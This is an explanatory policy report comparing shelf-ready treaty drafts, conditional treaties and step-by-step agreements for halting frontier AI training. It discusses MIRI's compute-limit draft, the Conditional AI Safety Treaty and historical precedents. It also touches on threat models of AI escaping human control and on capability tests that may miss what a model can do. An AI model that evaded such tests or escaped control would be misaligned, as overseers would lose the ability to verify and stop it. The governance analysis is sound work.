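# Shelf-ready drafts, conditional agreements and step-by-step deals: three ways to prepare an international agreement on AI

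## What are the three ways to prepare an AI agreement before a crisis?

An international agreement on AI is a written understanding between governments about how they, and the companies on their territory, develop and use artificial intelligence. Governments already have a fair number of these. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for stricter agreements, notes that many existing ones rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. None of the existing agreements requires a government to stop a company from training a system that looks too dangerous.

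Researchers who want such an obligation mostly want it between countries, because a state acting alone faces several problems. AI chips come from a global supply chain, so a state needs foreign help to check who is training what. The damage from a dangerous system would cross borders. And a government that holds back its own developers has to worry that rival governments won't do the same.

Agreement on binding limits still looks remote. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a research paper from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only once a crisis has made inaction too damaging. This is a forecast based on three crises in other fields: the financial crash of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19. If it is even half right, the useful work has to happen before the crisis, because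 the same case studies suggest that governments do badly when they try to build institutions from scratch afterwards.

Governments can prepare an AI agreement before a crisis in three ways. They can write a shelf-ready draft, which is a treaty written in advance and left unsigned until they want it. They can sign a conditional agreement now, with some obligations that start only when a stated condition is met. Or they can make a series of small step-by-step agreements, each taking effect immediately and meant to make the next easier.

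The choice has become pressing in late 2026 because the two countries with the most advanced AI have begun to talk, but neither has accepted a limit. In September the White House said that a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

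### The stages of a treaty

The three approaches differ mainly in how far they take an agreement from a blank page to a working rule. Most of the rules for this process are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), and the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains the practice.

Anyone can write the first draft, including a ministry, a think tank or a professor. Governments then negotiate the wording and adopt the text. At an international conference, adoption takes two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. In a smaller group, every state that took part has to consent. The negotiators then fix the text as definitive, but none of these steps commits a government to follow it.

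Signing also usually commits a state to little. In most treaties among many countries, signature is "subject to ratification", and a state that signs on those terms only has to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. Two countries making a treaty with each other can instead choose a definitive signature, which binds them immediately if the treaty allows it.

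Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty. It comes after signature because governments need time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires. Even after a vote in parliament, the state must deliver a formal document to the other parties or to the official who keeps the treaty. There is generally no deadline for ratification.

The treaty then enters into force, which means it becomes law between its parties. The text itself normally sets the conditions for this. The 1967 refugee protocol needed six states to join, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs every country listed in its annex, so a single country can delay it for all the others. If the text sets no conditions, every state that negotiated it must consent first. The process can be slow. The Vienna Convention itself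 opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

Under provisional application, states agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force. A 1994 agreement on the law of the sea provided that, if it was not in force by 16 November of that year, states would apply it provisionally from then on. One weakness is that, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a state can stop applying the treaty by giving notice that it does not intend to join.

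The last stage is implementation, when governments do what they promised, such as passing a law, sending inspectors or ordering a company to stop. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

Treaties can stay at any of these points for a long time. In recent examples from the United Nations treaty collection, the General Assembly adopted a convention on cargo documents in December 2025 but left signing until the second half of 2026, and an agreement on marine life in the high seas met its conditions for entry into force in September 2025.

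### Where each approach stops and waits

Two questions separate the approaches. What have governments agreed today? And what must still happen before anyone has a duty to act?

With a shelf-ready draft, governments have agreed on wording at most. Before the text binds them, they must still decide to use it, sign it, ratify it and bring it into force. Until they sign, they do not even have the limited duty to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. How much they have agreed depends on who wrote the draft. One written by a single ministry records only that government's wishes. Chatham House envisions a more advanced draft, in which states settle the main obligations and language early and leave the hardest questions, including enforcement, for later.

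With a conditional agreement, governments agree on the obligation itself. They sign and ratify the treaty and bring it into force, but the obligation binds them in practice only once a trigger, meaning a specified event or measurement, switches it on. This moment is called activation. The idea grew out of if-then commitments, promises of the form "if AI systems reach capability X, we will do Y". In 2024 the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory used this idea in TIME to propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, whose members would halt unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control.

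Conditions for entry into force normally concern what governments do, such as how many ratify, while a trigger concerns developments in AI. Negotiators could in principle merge the two, since a treaty enters into force in whatever manner its text provides, so that nothing binds until a dangerous system appears. This seems worse than bringing the treaty into force early, because in the meantime the parties would owe each other only the duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. For states that have ratified, the Vienna Convention also makes that duty conditional on entry into force not being "unduly delayed". If the treaty is already in force and only the halt awaits the trigger, inspectors can start work on the first day. Scholefield and colleagues design their later version of the conditional treaty roughly this way, with audits of the largest models from the start and a pause only if AI safety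 institutes, the public bodies that test models, find the risk unacceptable.

In the step-by-step approach, governments have agreed on something small, and it applies now. The US–China alert channel is the obvious current example. A hotline or an exchange of testing methods can often skip most of the formal stages because it requires no change in domestic law. No text exists for the larger commitment, so governments would still have to negotiate a halt before anyone was bound by it. The hope that one agreement will make the next easier rests on politics, because nothing in the law of treaties connects them.

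Real proposals combine these approaches. A shelf-ready draft can include a trigger, and two governments could treat a modest conditional agreement as one step among several. The best single test for classifying a mixed proposal is whether the states have consented to the demanding obligation itself or have only agreed to discuss, draft or work towards it.

### Two states and a halt

To see how the three approaches differ, suppose two states, A and B, are each home to companies that train the most capable AI models. Neither government will stop the training today, but both would want it to halt in both countries at once if either of two situations arose.

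One possible trigger is the appearance of an AI system that can do AI research without people. Such a system might speed up the development of its successors and leave governments less time to react. Scholefield and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report*, to which 33 countries contributed, lists AI development among the capabilities associated with loss of control. To use this trigger, A and B would need a capability evaluation (a test of what a model can do) and a threshold (the value at which the trigger is met). They might set the threshold at completing nine in ten of a fixed set of research projects with no human help.

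The other is serious cross-border damage caused by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own by using software and other tools. Somebody has to establish what happened, how bad it was and whose agent did it, which a test score can't show.

| Approach | What A and B put on paper today | What must still happen before training halts |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf-ready draft | The full text of a halt treaty, unsigned | Both governments decide to use it, sign it, ratify it and bring it into force |
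| Conditional agreement | A treaty in force, with the halt, both triggers and a way of judging them | One of the triggers is met, and the parties accept that it is |
| Step-by-step approach | A small working agreement, such as an incident channel | A and B negotiate a halt, then take it through the treaty stages |

Suppose that an agent run by a company in B breaks into hospital systems in A and shuts them down. With a shelf-ready draft, A's foreign minister has a text to send to B that afternoon, and B can refuse it or ask for changes. With a conditional agreement, A presents its evidence and demands the halt that B has already agreed to. B may answer that the damage was not "serious", or that a criminal was steering the agent. With an incident channel, officials in A can warn their counterparts quickly, and B may well shut the agent down, though neither side is obliged to halt an agent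 at the other's request.

### Four yardsticks

Four criteria cover most of what matters in comparing the approaches. They conflict because a promise that requires no sacrifice today is easy to make, but a rival learns very little from it.

Political feasibility is whether the governments now in office could agree to an approach. An approach does well if it requires few sacrifices before a crisis and can pass the legislatures that must approve it. It also needs the right countries to join. The Existential Risk Observatory and Scholefield and colleagues agree that a conditional treaty must include the United States and China, so a treaty signed by forty other states without them would still do badly on feasibility.

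Credibility is whether others can expect a government to keep its promise when doing so goes against its interests. For A, that might be when its companies are six months ahead. Legal form helps somewhat, but an approach is credible mainly if a breach would be easy to see and would hurt the country that commits it. Scholefield and colleagues cite a finding by Hoffman and others that treaties have been more effective when they deal with trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. That is slightly discouraging for a treaty about halting AI training, unless its drafters attach trade penalties to it.

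Speed of activation is the time from the triggering event to the day developers in A and B must stop. How fast it needs to be depends on how quickly AI advances, and people disagree about that. The Existential Risk Observatory argued in 2024 that a single breakthrough could put human-like AI within a few months' training time. If so, activation within days or weeks would be good, and a treaty that took a year to ratify would be useless however good its text. The same essay quotes Yann LeCun, then the head of AI at Meta, who compared worrying about existential risk from AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. If AI advances more slowly, a treaty that takes longer to activate could still work.

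Resistance to gaming and dispute is about the trigger. A state can game a trigger by keeping it formally unmet while the danger it stands for is present, for instance by giving a model an easy test or by not testing its strongest model. It can also game a trigger by declaring it met, as A might if a halt would hurt B more. Disputes can arise without bad faith when two competent teams read the same evidence differently. An approach does well when experts from both states would reach the same answer from the same evidence, and when neither government can change that answer by its own conduct. A shelf-ready draft with no trigger has no measurement to rig, though governments can still disagree about whether it is time to use the draft. Even an incident channel has a small version of the problem, because somebody in B has to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report.

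## How does a shelf-ready draft work, and what does it leave undone?

A shelf-ready draft moves the slow part of treaty-making to a time when nobody is in a hurry. Chatham House calls such drafts "off-the-shelf" agreements and says that government offices around the world already hold unused texts on arms control, trade, finance and climate. The only one it describes, the 2016 Kigali Amendment to cut a family of refrigerant gases, is a less straightforward example than it appears.

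### What Chatham House wants on the shelf

Chatham House sets three conditions for a draft to be useful after a crisis. States must settle its scope and purpose. The rest should come in separable parts, so that governments can choose the ones that match the crisis and amend them later. And the people who carry it out should be ready to use existing enforcement bodies, either instead of new ones or alongside them.

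The condition about the core is hard to meet. Diplomats call the first full text of a proposed agreement a "zero draft", and Chatham House wants states to agree at that stage on the key obligations, the technical and political language, how to implement the obligations and, in general terms, how to handle compliance and enforcement. A think tank can write all of that down but can't make states agree to it, so governments would have to hold something close to a negotiation just to prepare the draft. Chatham House suggests doing this informally, perhaps at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where officials could try out ideas without committing their governments.

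Chatham House asks states to agree on enforcement in outline, but would leave the hardest enforcement questions until they approve the treaty. That may work for a duty to report accidents, but it probably doesn't work for a halt to AI training, because a state has no reason to accept a halt, even in principle, until it knows how it would catch another state cheating.

The advice to use existing bodies is sensible, but no international body inspects AI data centres today. An existing body may also be too weak for the job. Chatham House itself says that the World Health Organization was already weakened when COVID-19 arrived and had no enforcement powers.

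### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has written a draft that could go on the shelf. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. The institute published a shorter account, MIRI's *Summary*, in May 2026. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

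Inspectors can't safely test for that. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. So they instead limit training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Under the draft, states would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval in advance, and smaller runs would need none. Nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the proposed ban threshold as of mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train new ones of that size.

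Compute limits only work if inspectors can find the computers. States would have 120 days from entry into force to locate every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it into a monitored facility. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s running at half capacity would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who stayed just under the cluster limit could therefore secretly do a training run that required approval, but would struggle to do a banned one.

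The Coalition Technical Body, an inspection organisation, would coordinate the monitoring, test new models and propose changes to the limits. An Executive Council above it would start with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new decision, and either could veto the technical body. For runs that need approval, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve in writing. Each country would also keep monitoring with its own intelligence agencies, because Scher and colleagues don't expect either country to rely on what others tell it.

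Other articles would restrict research into better training algorithms and more powerful AI chips, and let any party ask for a short-notice inspection of another. Parties could use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes against a project heading for superintelligence, even in a country that never joined. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

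The draft meets some of Chatham House's conditions better than others. Its core is detailed, but no government has agreed to it. The parts are also hard to separate. Scher and colleagues expect governments to spread them over several agreements, but by their own reasoning a compute limit fails without the research limit, because better algorithms would produce the same abilities with less computing. Both limits depend on knowing where the chips are. A government that adopted only the popular half of the provisions would get much less than half the protection. The technical body would be new, although it would borrow many of its methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

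### What the drafters left blank

Scher and colleagues say that their text is an illustration and that their numbers are best guesses that need further study. They leave much of the detail to annexes that haven't been written yet. One annex would define an AI chip, and an exporter's whole business could depend on whether its product fits that definition. Others would list the manufacturing equipment that states must track and describe how inspectors would monitor training runs and chip factories.

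Some of the gaps are political. The drafters leave open which countries might join the United States and China on the Executive Council. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would almost certainly object if Taiwan signed as a state, so the drafters suggest copying an arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities through an agreement that also involves the United States. They give examples of what might justify lifting the restrictions, such as a years-long record of solving safety problems, but don't choose any. Governments would also have to work out how to impose the agreement's terms at home. In the United States, for example, the government might have to seize privately owned chips under its power to take property for public use, and pay the owners.

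None of the fifteen articles deals with ratification or entry into force, yet several deadlines, including the 120 days for finding the chips, run from the date of entry into force. If negotiators added nothing, the Vienna Convention's default would apply, and the agreement would enter into force only once every negotiating state had consented to be bound. That would be tolerable with two countries, but with forty, any one of them could hold up the agreement.

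Negotiators would have to decide even on the verbs. In the 2025 text, each party "does not develop" superintelligence. In a version that *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes, each party "shall not develop" it. Treaty lawyers generally use "shall" for a binding duty and softer verbs for anything less. The difference here may be only stylistic, but a negotiator would certainly ask about it.

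### How a stored draft ages

A draft about AI goes out of date while it waits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore permits more capable models every year that it stays at 10²⁴. To go on catching the same abilities, the draft's limits would have to shrink roughly like this:

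| Limit in the draft | 2025 value | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training (FLOP) | 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Ban on further training of older models (FLOP) | 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Approval needed (FLOP) | 10²² | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Largest unmonitored cluster (H100 chips) | 16 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

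The last cell is worrying because a fifth of an H100 has roughly the capacity of a home computer. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. After four years on the shelf, the same level of protection would mean monitoring people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be undesirable even if it were possible.

The table is only a rough guide, because progress comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. The drafters also set their ban below the level they think dangerous, so the first year or two of progress may only narrow that margin.

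If the treaty were in force, the technical body could lower the limits, and its director-general could do so alone for thirty days in an emergency. The treaty's research restrictions would also make the limits go out of date more slowly. A draft that isn't in force has neither protection. The drafters could make the text last longer by leaving the numbers out, as the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the IAEA. But then negotiators would have to settle the numbers during the crisis, which is work the draft should spare them.

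Updating the numbers won't fix everything. Scher and colleagues focus on training because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could advance superintelligence much. That judgement is now more than a year old. If it no longer holds, governments would also need rules on running models, which the drafters expect to be more intrusive than rules on training.

### Did drafts save time after Chernobyl and at Kigali?

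A reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded on 26 April 1986. On 21 May the IAEA's board of governors decided to have government experts draft two agreements, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them deal with it, as the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records. The IAEA General Conference adopted both in September. The warning convention is dated 26 September, five months after the explosion, and came into force on 27 October, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

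The experts built on earlier work. In 1983 and 1984 the IAEA had developed two sets of non-binding guidelines, one on emergency assistance between countries and one on which accidents to report and what information to exchange when radioactive material crosses a border. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had helped draft the reporting guidelines and that they became the basis of the warning convention. The preamble to the assistance convention also refers to the agency's earlier work on guidelines (IAEA, 2019). An overview by Watanabe mentions two older steps, a 1959 IAEA plan for sending help after accidents and a 1963 mutual aid agreement between the agency and four Nordic countries.

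This is decent evidence that drafts save time, but nobody can say how long the talks would have taken without the guidelines. The IAEA also had a staff, a board and a conference ready to use, and any of these might have mattered as much as the wording. Soviet officials had already worked on the substance, which may have helped most because the ideas were not new to them. Four researchers at one American institute wrote MIRI's draft, so it lacks that advantage.

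The negotiators also left proposals for further measures to the IAEA's board for later discussion, according to the Los Angeles Times. The conventions that did pass cover what states do after an accident, when they must raise the alarm and may ask for help. Neither tells a government which reactors it may build or run. The closest AI equivalent would be a duty to warn other governments of incidents, and the Chernobyl record suggests that a good draft of such a duty could become law within months. It offers much less evidence that a ban on training could become law as quickly.

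The guidelines also failed to produce a prompt warning from the Soviet Union, which had helped write them. The head of the Soviet delegation, Boris Shcherbina, blamed the delay on a failure to understand how big the accident was and that contamination would cross borders. Soviet authorities left it unclear whether the new convention would have made any difference.

Chatham House's own example is the Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in fridges and air conditioners, to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Chatham House says that a US-led amendment was fully drafted years before governments were ready to support it, and that this let them move relatively quickly once they were. But governments first proposed the amendment in 2009 and adopted it in 2016, so having a draft did not prevent a seven-year delay between proposal and adoption.

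Both readings can be right. A draft may well have shortened the final stretch of negotiations, though Chatham House doesn't estimate by how much. It clearly didn't create the political will, and because there was no sudden shock in 2016, the case doesn't show how a stored text performs in an emergency. The negotiators were also amending a working treaty that its members were used to tightening.

Kigali also differs from AI in that the draft's subject hardly changed while governments argued. An HFC molecule warmed the planet as much in 2016 as in 2009. If the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold each year, a seven-year wait would lower the equivalent threshold for MIRI's ban from 10²⁴ FLOP to below 10²¹.

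### Objections to relying on a draft

A draft binds no one, and states would still need time to sign and ratify it. Chatham House concedes that the use of any draft would depend on political will at the time. MIRI responds to critics who say that the will is missing that policies often lack political will until it suddenly appears, and that an alarming near miss or a wave of public support could change the situation quickly.

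A draft costs little and means governments are prepared if the political will appears. But if it appears in Washington and not in Beijing, the text does nothing. Governments can partly make up for this with domestic emergency powers, which Chatham House also recommends. These powers would take effect under conditions written in advance and let officials temporarily restrict AI systems, subject to court and public scrutiny. A government that had them could at least stop its own companies while diplomats worked on the treaty.

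Another complaint is that the draft may not address the crisis that occurs. Chatham House's possible crises include AI failures that freeze financial markets and autonomous weapons that cross a red line, while MIRI's draft is about training. If the agent from state B that shuts down hospitals in state A, in the earlier case, runs on an existing model, the draft would restrict further training of that model and of new ones. But people could go on running it, since one of the draft's aims is to preserve access to current AI, so the draft wouldn't contain what state A's public was asking for.

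A draft's reason for acting can also differ from a government's. The MIRI draft starts from the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out that the book argues "far less fully" that a treaty is the best remedy and that governments must enact it now. Scher and colleagues address both points, arguing for instance that stopping early is safer than stopping late because nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear. They add that a government could back the halt out of fear of war, mass unemployment or misuse of AI. But a government shaken by a market crash may not want to adopt a text whose preamble is about human extinction.

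The best reply is to store several modest texts instead of one large one. Chatham House's menu supports this approach, as does its suggestion that international organisations prepare procedures that need no new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has crisis arrangements that it could extend to shocks caused by AI. Separate texts work better for narrow duties than for a halt, because the parts of a halt depend on one another.

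The third worry is that a draft can excuse inaction. A minister who has one can tell parliament that the government has prepared, and then do nothing else. Chatham House sees it as an advantage that drafting in calm times requires neither immediate spending nor agreement on the most contentious questions. A sceptic would say that this makes it easier for governments to put off both.

Alongside their draft, Scher and colleagues list measures that governments could start today, such as tracking AI chips, setting up hotlines between the United States and China, and funding research on verification. Some of these take years. They cite one estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that let inspectors check remotely what the chips are doing, and they know of no significant progress since that estimate. Until such features exist, inspectors would probably have to monitor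 data centres continuously on site, or the chips would have to stay off.

It is hard to know whether drafts make governments lazier. But a government that stored the MIRI text and skipped this preparation would still have to find the chips, train the inspectors and replace most of the numbers in the draft when it wanted the treaty.

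## How does an agreement signed now but activated later work?

In a conditional agreement, governments make almost all the important decisions before a crisis, whereas a stored draft leaves those decisions until the crisis has come. A and B consent now to a later halt, while neither can be sure whose companies will be ahead when it takes effect. The main question they leave open is whether the trigger has occurred, so a great deal depends on how the drafters word the trigger. The people who have proposed such treaties for AI have so far written fairly little about that.

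### From company promises to a treaty

In AI, the idea started as a proposed commitment by companies. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked the major developers to set out which safety measures they would take if they found particular dangerous capabilities in their systems. They saw these commitments as a stopgap until regulation was ready. *Science* published the paper in May 2024, and its 25 authors included researchers in China, North America and Europe.

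One proposal is for governments to agree now on policies that would trigger automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones. Strict rules would take effect if progress was fast and relax if it slowed. This is politically attractive because people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive, or whether it will, could agree on what to do without settling that question first.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He calls the "if" part a tripwire. In his example, a model crosses the tripwire if it could coach someone with a college education but no deep expertise through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The person would have perhaps $50,000 and six months, and the model would have to give them a substantial chance of success, for instance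 above 10%.

The "then" part limits what the developer may do with such a model. The developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it, and would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appeared. The restriction lasts only until the safeguards exist.

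Karnofsky (2024) followed this in December with a second essay, on which capabilities to use as tripwires. By then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published frameworks of roughly this kind. The earlier Carnegie Endowment essay acknowledged that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and concluded that the approach would need regulation in the long run, and probably international coordination. Some companies have since weakened their promises.

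### Two versions of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In November 2024, the Existential Risk Observatory proposed in a TIME essay that states, rather than companies, make the promise. Scholefield, Martin and Barten developed this idea into a fuller proposal in March 2025. The Observatory presents their paper as a continuation of the essay, but a government deciding whether to sign would find large differences between the two.

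| | TIME essay, November 2024 | Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What applies from the first day | No limits on developers | Audits of models, security and management for developers above a compute threshold, and reports from cloud companies on their customers |
| What sets off the pause | AI gets too close to loss of control | AI safety institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse |
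| What stops | Any potentially unsafe training in the member countries | Development of the model in question |
| How developers can continue | By showing a loss-of-control risk below about 0.002% a year | No procedure given, though presumably by convincing the institutes |

All the obligations are conditional in the first version, but only the pause is conditional in the second. Scholefield and colleagues want public auditors to examine models during development, at intervals that the institutes approve, with access to at least some of a model's inner workings. They also want accredited private auditors to check whether companies protect their models from theft and manage risk properly. All of this would apply even if no dangerous model ever appeared.

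That weakens one of the main arguments for the treaty. Otto Barten, who directs the Observatory and co-wrote the paper, said in a podcast interview, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), that someone who doubts AI will become so capable has no rational reason to refuse to sign. This is nearly true of the TIME version, though a sceptic might worry that somebody would declare the trigger met when it wasn't. But under the later version, a sceptical government would expose its companies' most valuable secrets to inspectors to guard against a danger it doesn't expect.

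I̶t̶ is still the better design, because a conditional pause without audits depends on luck.

The institutes can notice that a model is close to the trigger only if they already have access to it, trained staff, and earlier results to compare it with.

The narrower pause is harder to defend. If the institutes stop one model built in A, B's companies can carry on until one of their models also fails, which gives A's government a strong reason to dispute the finding. A halt in both countries at once removes much of that incentive, and it is closer to what Barten says a treaty is for. His interviewer asked whether the idea was to have a text ready for countries to adopt quickly once danger came near, which would be a shelf-ready draft. Barten instead described countries agreeing now to pause later. He argued that each would like to act but will only do so if it knows the other is doing the same,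 and that signing early settles this in advance.

### What a trigger clause has to settle

The drafters first have to choose what will activate the agreement, which could be a test score, an event such as an accident, or an expert judgement about risk. Scholefield and colleagues chose expert judgement. Experts can take account of dangers nobody foresaw when the treaty was signed, but a government can't easily predict when their judgement will activate it. A test score is more predictable, but the test may measure the wrong thing, and good tests for dangerous capabilities are hard to build.

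The parties then set the threshold, which should be below the level they fear. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't reliably show that it doesn't, since a model may do better with different instructions or a little more training. They conclude that decisions based on such tests need large safety margins. The Carnegie Endowment essay calls this margin a buffer. The "then" part starts when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it.

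Someone has to determine whether a model has reached the threshold. The TIME essay assigns this to the AI safety institutes, along with the harder job of deciding how close to the threshold is too close. When the Observatory shared the essay online, one reader complained that it promised a solution but left the crucial details to others. The Observatory accepted that it had only outlined the treaty and that others would have to work out when to pause. A short essay can reasonably leave that out, but two governments couldn't sign a treaty without settling it.

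The clause also has to set the burden of proof. Of the researchers Scholefield and colleagues review, Righetti looks for tests that would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, while Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to show that their models are safe. If experts can't agree, training would continue under a treaty that took the first approach and stop under one that took the second.

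The agreement needs to define what happens after the trigger as precisely as the trigger itself. A requirement to "halt unsafe training" doesn't specify which training runs count, how many days companies have to stop, or whether they may keep using the model that activated it.

How long the halt would last and how it would end have had the least attention. The TIME essay takes its figure of 0.002% a year from what it describes as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. The later paper cites a different nuclear figure, an American goal of less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a reactor's core, which is five times higher. Reactor engineers can estimate such numbers from decades of operating records, but nobody can currently calculate the yearly chance that an AI system will escape control. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI institute as saying that its tests can't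 certify a system as safe. A developer probably couldn't prove that its system met the 0.002% threshold, so the halt would have no practical end. The pause Barten describes in the interview has much the same problem, because it applies while alignment, the problem of making AI reliably act as people intend, has not been "conclusively solved".

Last, the parties need to know what would release them from the agreement. The Carnegie Endowment essay suggests that early company promises could include an escape clause, letting a company stop complying if a competitor that had made no such promise came close to building more capable models. States have long written similar clauses.

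### The nuclear test ban and the battleship treaty

Two famous treaties show how much it matters whether a condition holds up the whole treaty or only one duty in it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It enters into force 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Several nuclear powers, including Britain, China and Russia, wanted to ensure that India, Pakistan and Israel would also be bound. India objected strongly to being named and has never signed.

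The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign it, while the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the US failure to ratify. More than 170 states have ratified, but the treaty's only fallback is a conference at which they can discuss how to speed up ratification.

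Yet the treaty has produced a working monitoring system without entering into force. The signatories set up a preparatory organisation in Vienna, which built a worldwide network of stations to detect explosions, and the network picked up all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Governments were willing to start monitoring early, but on-site inspections require entry into force, so after thirty years no inspector can demand one.

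This is a reason for an AI treaty to require ratification by only a few states, probably just the United States and China, and to set a date after which the states that have ratified can put it into force among themselves.

The United States, Britain and France signed the London Naval Treaty in March 1936, two months after Japan had walked out of the negotiations. They limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches. But they were afraid of being outgunned by a navy that had accepted no limits, so they added what became known as the escalator clause. If any signatory of the 1922 Washington naval treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches. Japan didn't accept it, so the limit rose.

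The trigger was a public act, or the lack of one, by a fixed date, and the treaty already contained the new limit, so nobody had to measure anything or negotiate again. The rest of the treaty, including the parties' duty to tell each other about building plans, stayed in force.

The tonnage limit was more difficult. A separate article let a party, after notifying and consulting the others, exceed the treaty's limits if a country outside the treaty built a ship that exceeded them. Whether a party could use this article depended on what was happening in Japanese shipyards, which Japan kept secret. In February 1938 the three governments asked Tokyo for an assurance that it was not building larger ships. Tokyo refused, they treated the refusal as reason enough, and in June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was already building the Yamato, which displaced over 60,000 tons and carried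 18-inch guns.

The parties couldn't uncover Japan's secret themselves, so they asked Japan about it and let a refusal to answer count against it. An AI treaty could do the same by treating a refusal to test a model as a failed test.

The British made a further mistake. They couldn't wait for the 1937 deadline without delaying their new ships, so they ordered 14-inch guns and were stuck with them. The Americans had a design that could take either size, and they switched. Governments that sign a conditional halt should likewise work out beforehand how they would order companies to stop.

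The naval precedent is limited because its clause loosened a restriction, so each government was glad to use it. An AI trigger would instead impose a burden on the parties themselves, as the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions did on Iran. The naval clause is good evidence about how to write a condition, but much weaker evidence about whether a government would obey a painful one. The clause's closest match in AI is the escape clause in company promises.

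### A clause for A and B

Here is how A and B might write the trigger for an AI system that can do AI research without people. The numbers are only illustrations.

1. Every three months, the testing institutes of A and B together test the most capable model of each company in either country, including unreleased models. Each model attempts the same 50 AI research projects without human help. The institutes write the projects and keep them secret.
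2. If a model completes 25 projects, the institutes start testing every month. No company in A or B may then begin a training run larger than the largest it has already finished.
3. If a model completes 45 projects, both governments order all companies on their territory to stop training models above the treaty's compute threshold. The companies have seven days to comply.
4. The institutes publish a joint finding within 14 days of each test. If one counts 45 projects and the other doesn't, the halt starts anyway and lasts 30 days, while a third institute repeats the test and settles the matter.
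5. If a company or government refuses a test, the model counts as having completed 45 projects.
6. A halt lasts six months and renews for another six unless both institutes accept that developers can keep such models under control. Training resumes in both countries on the same day.
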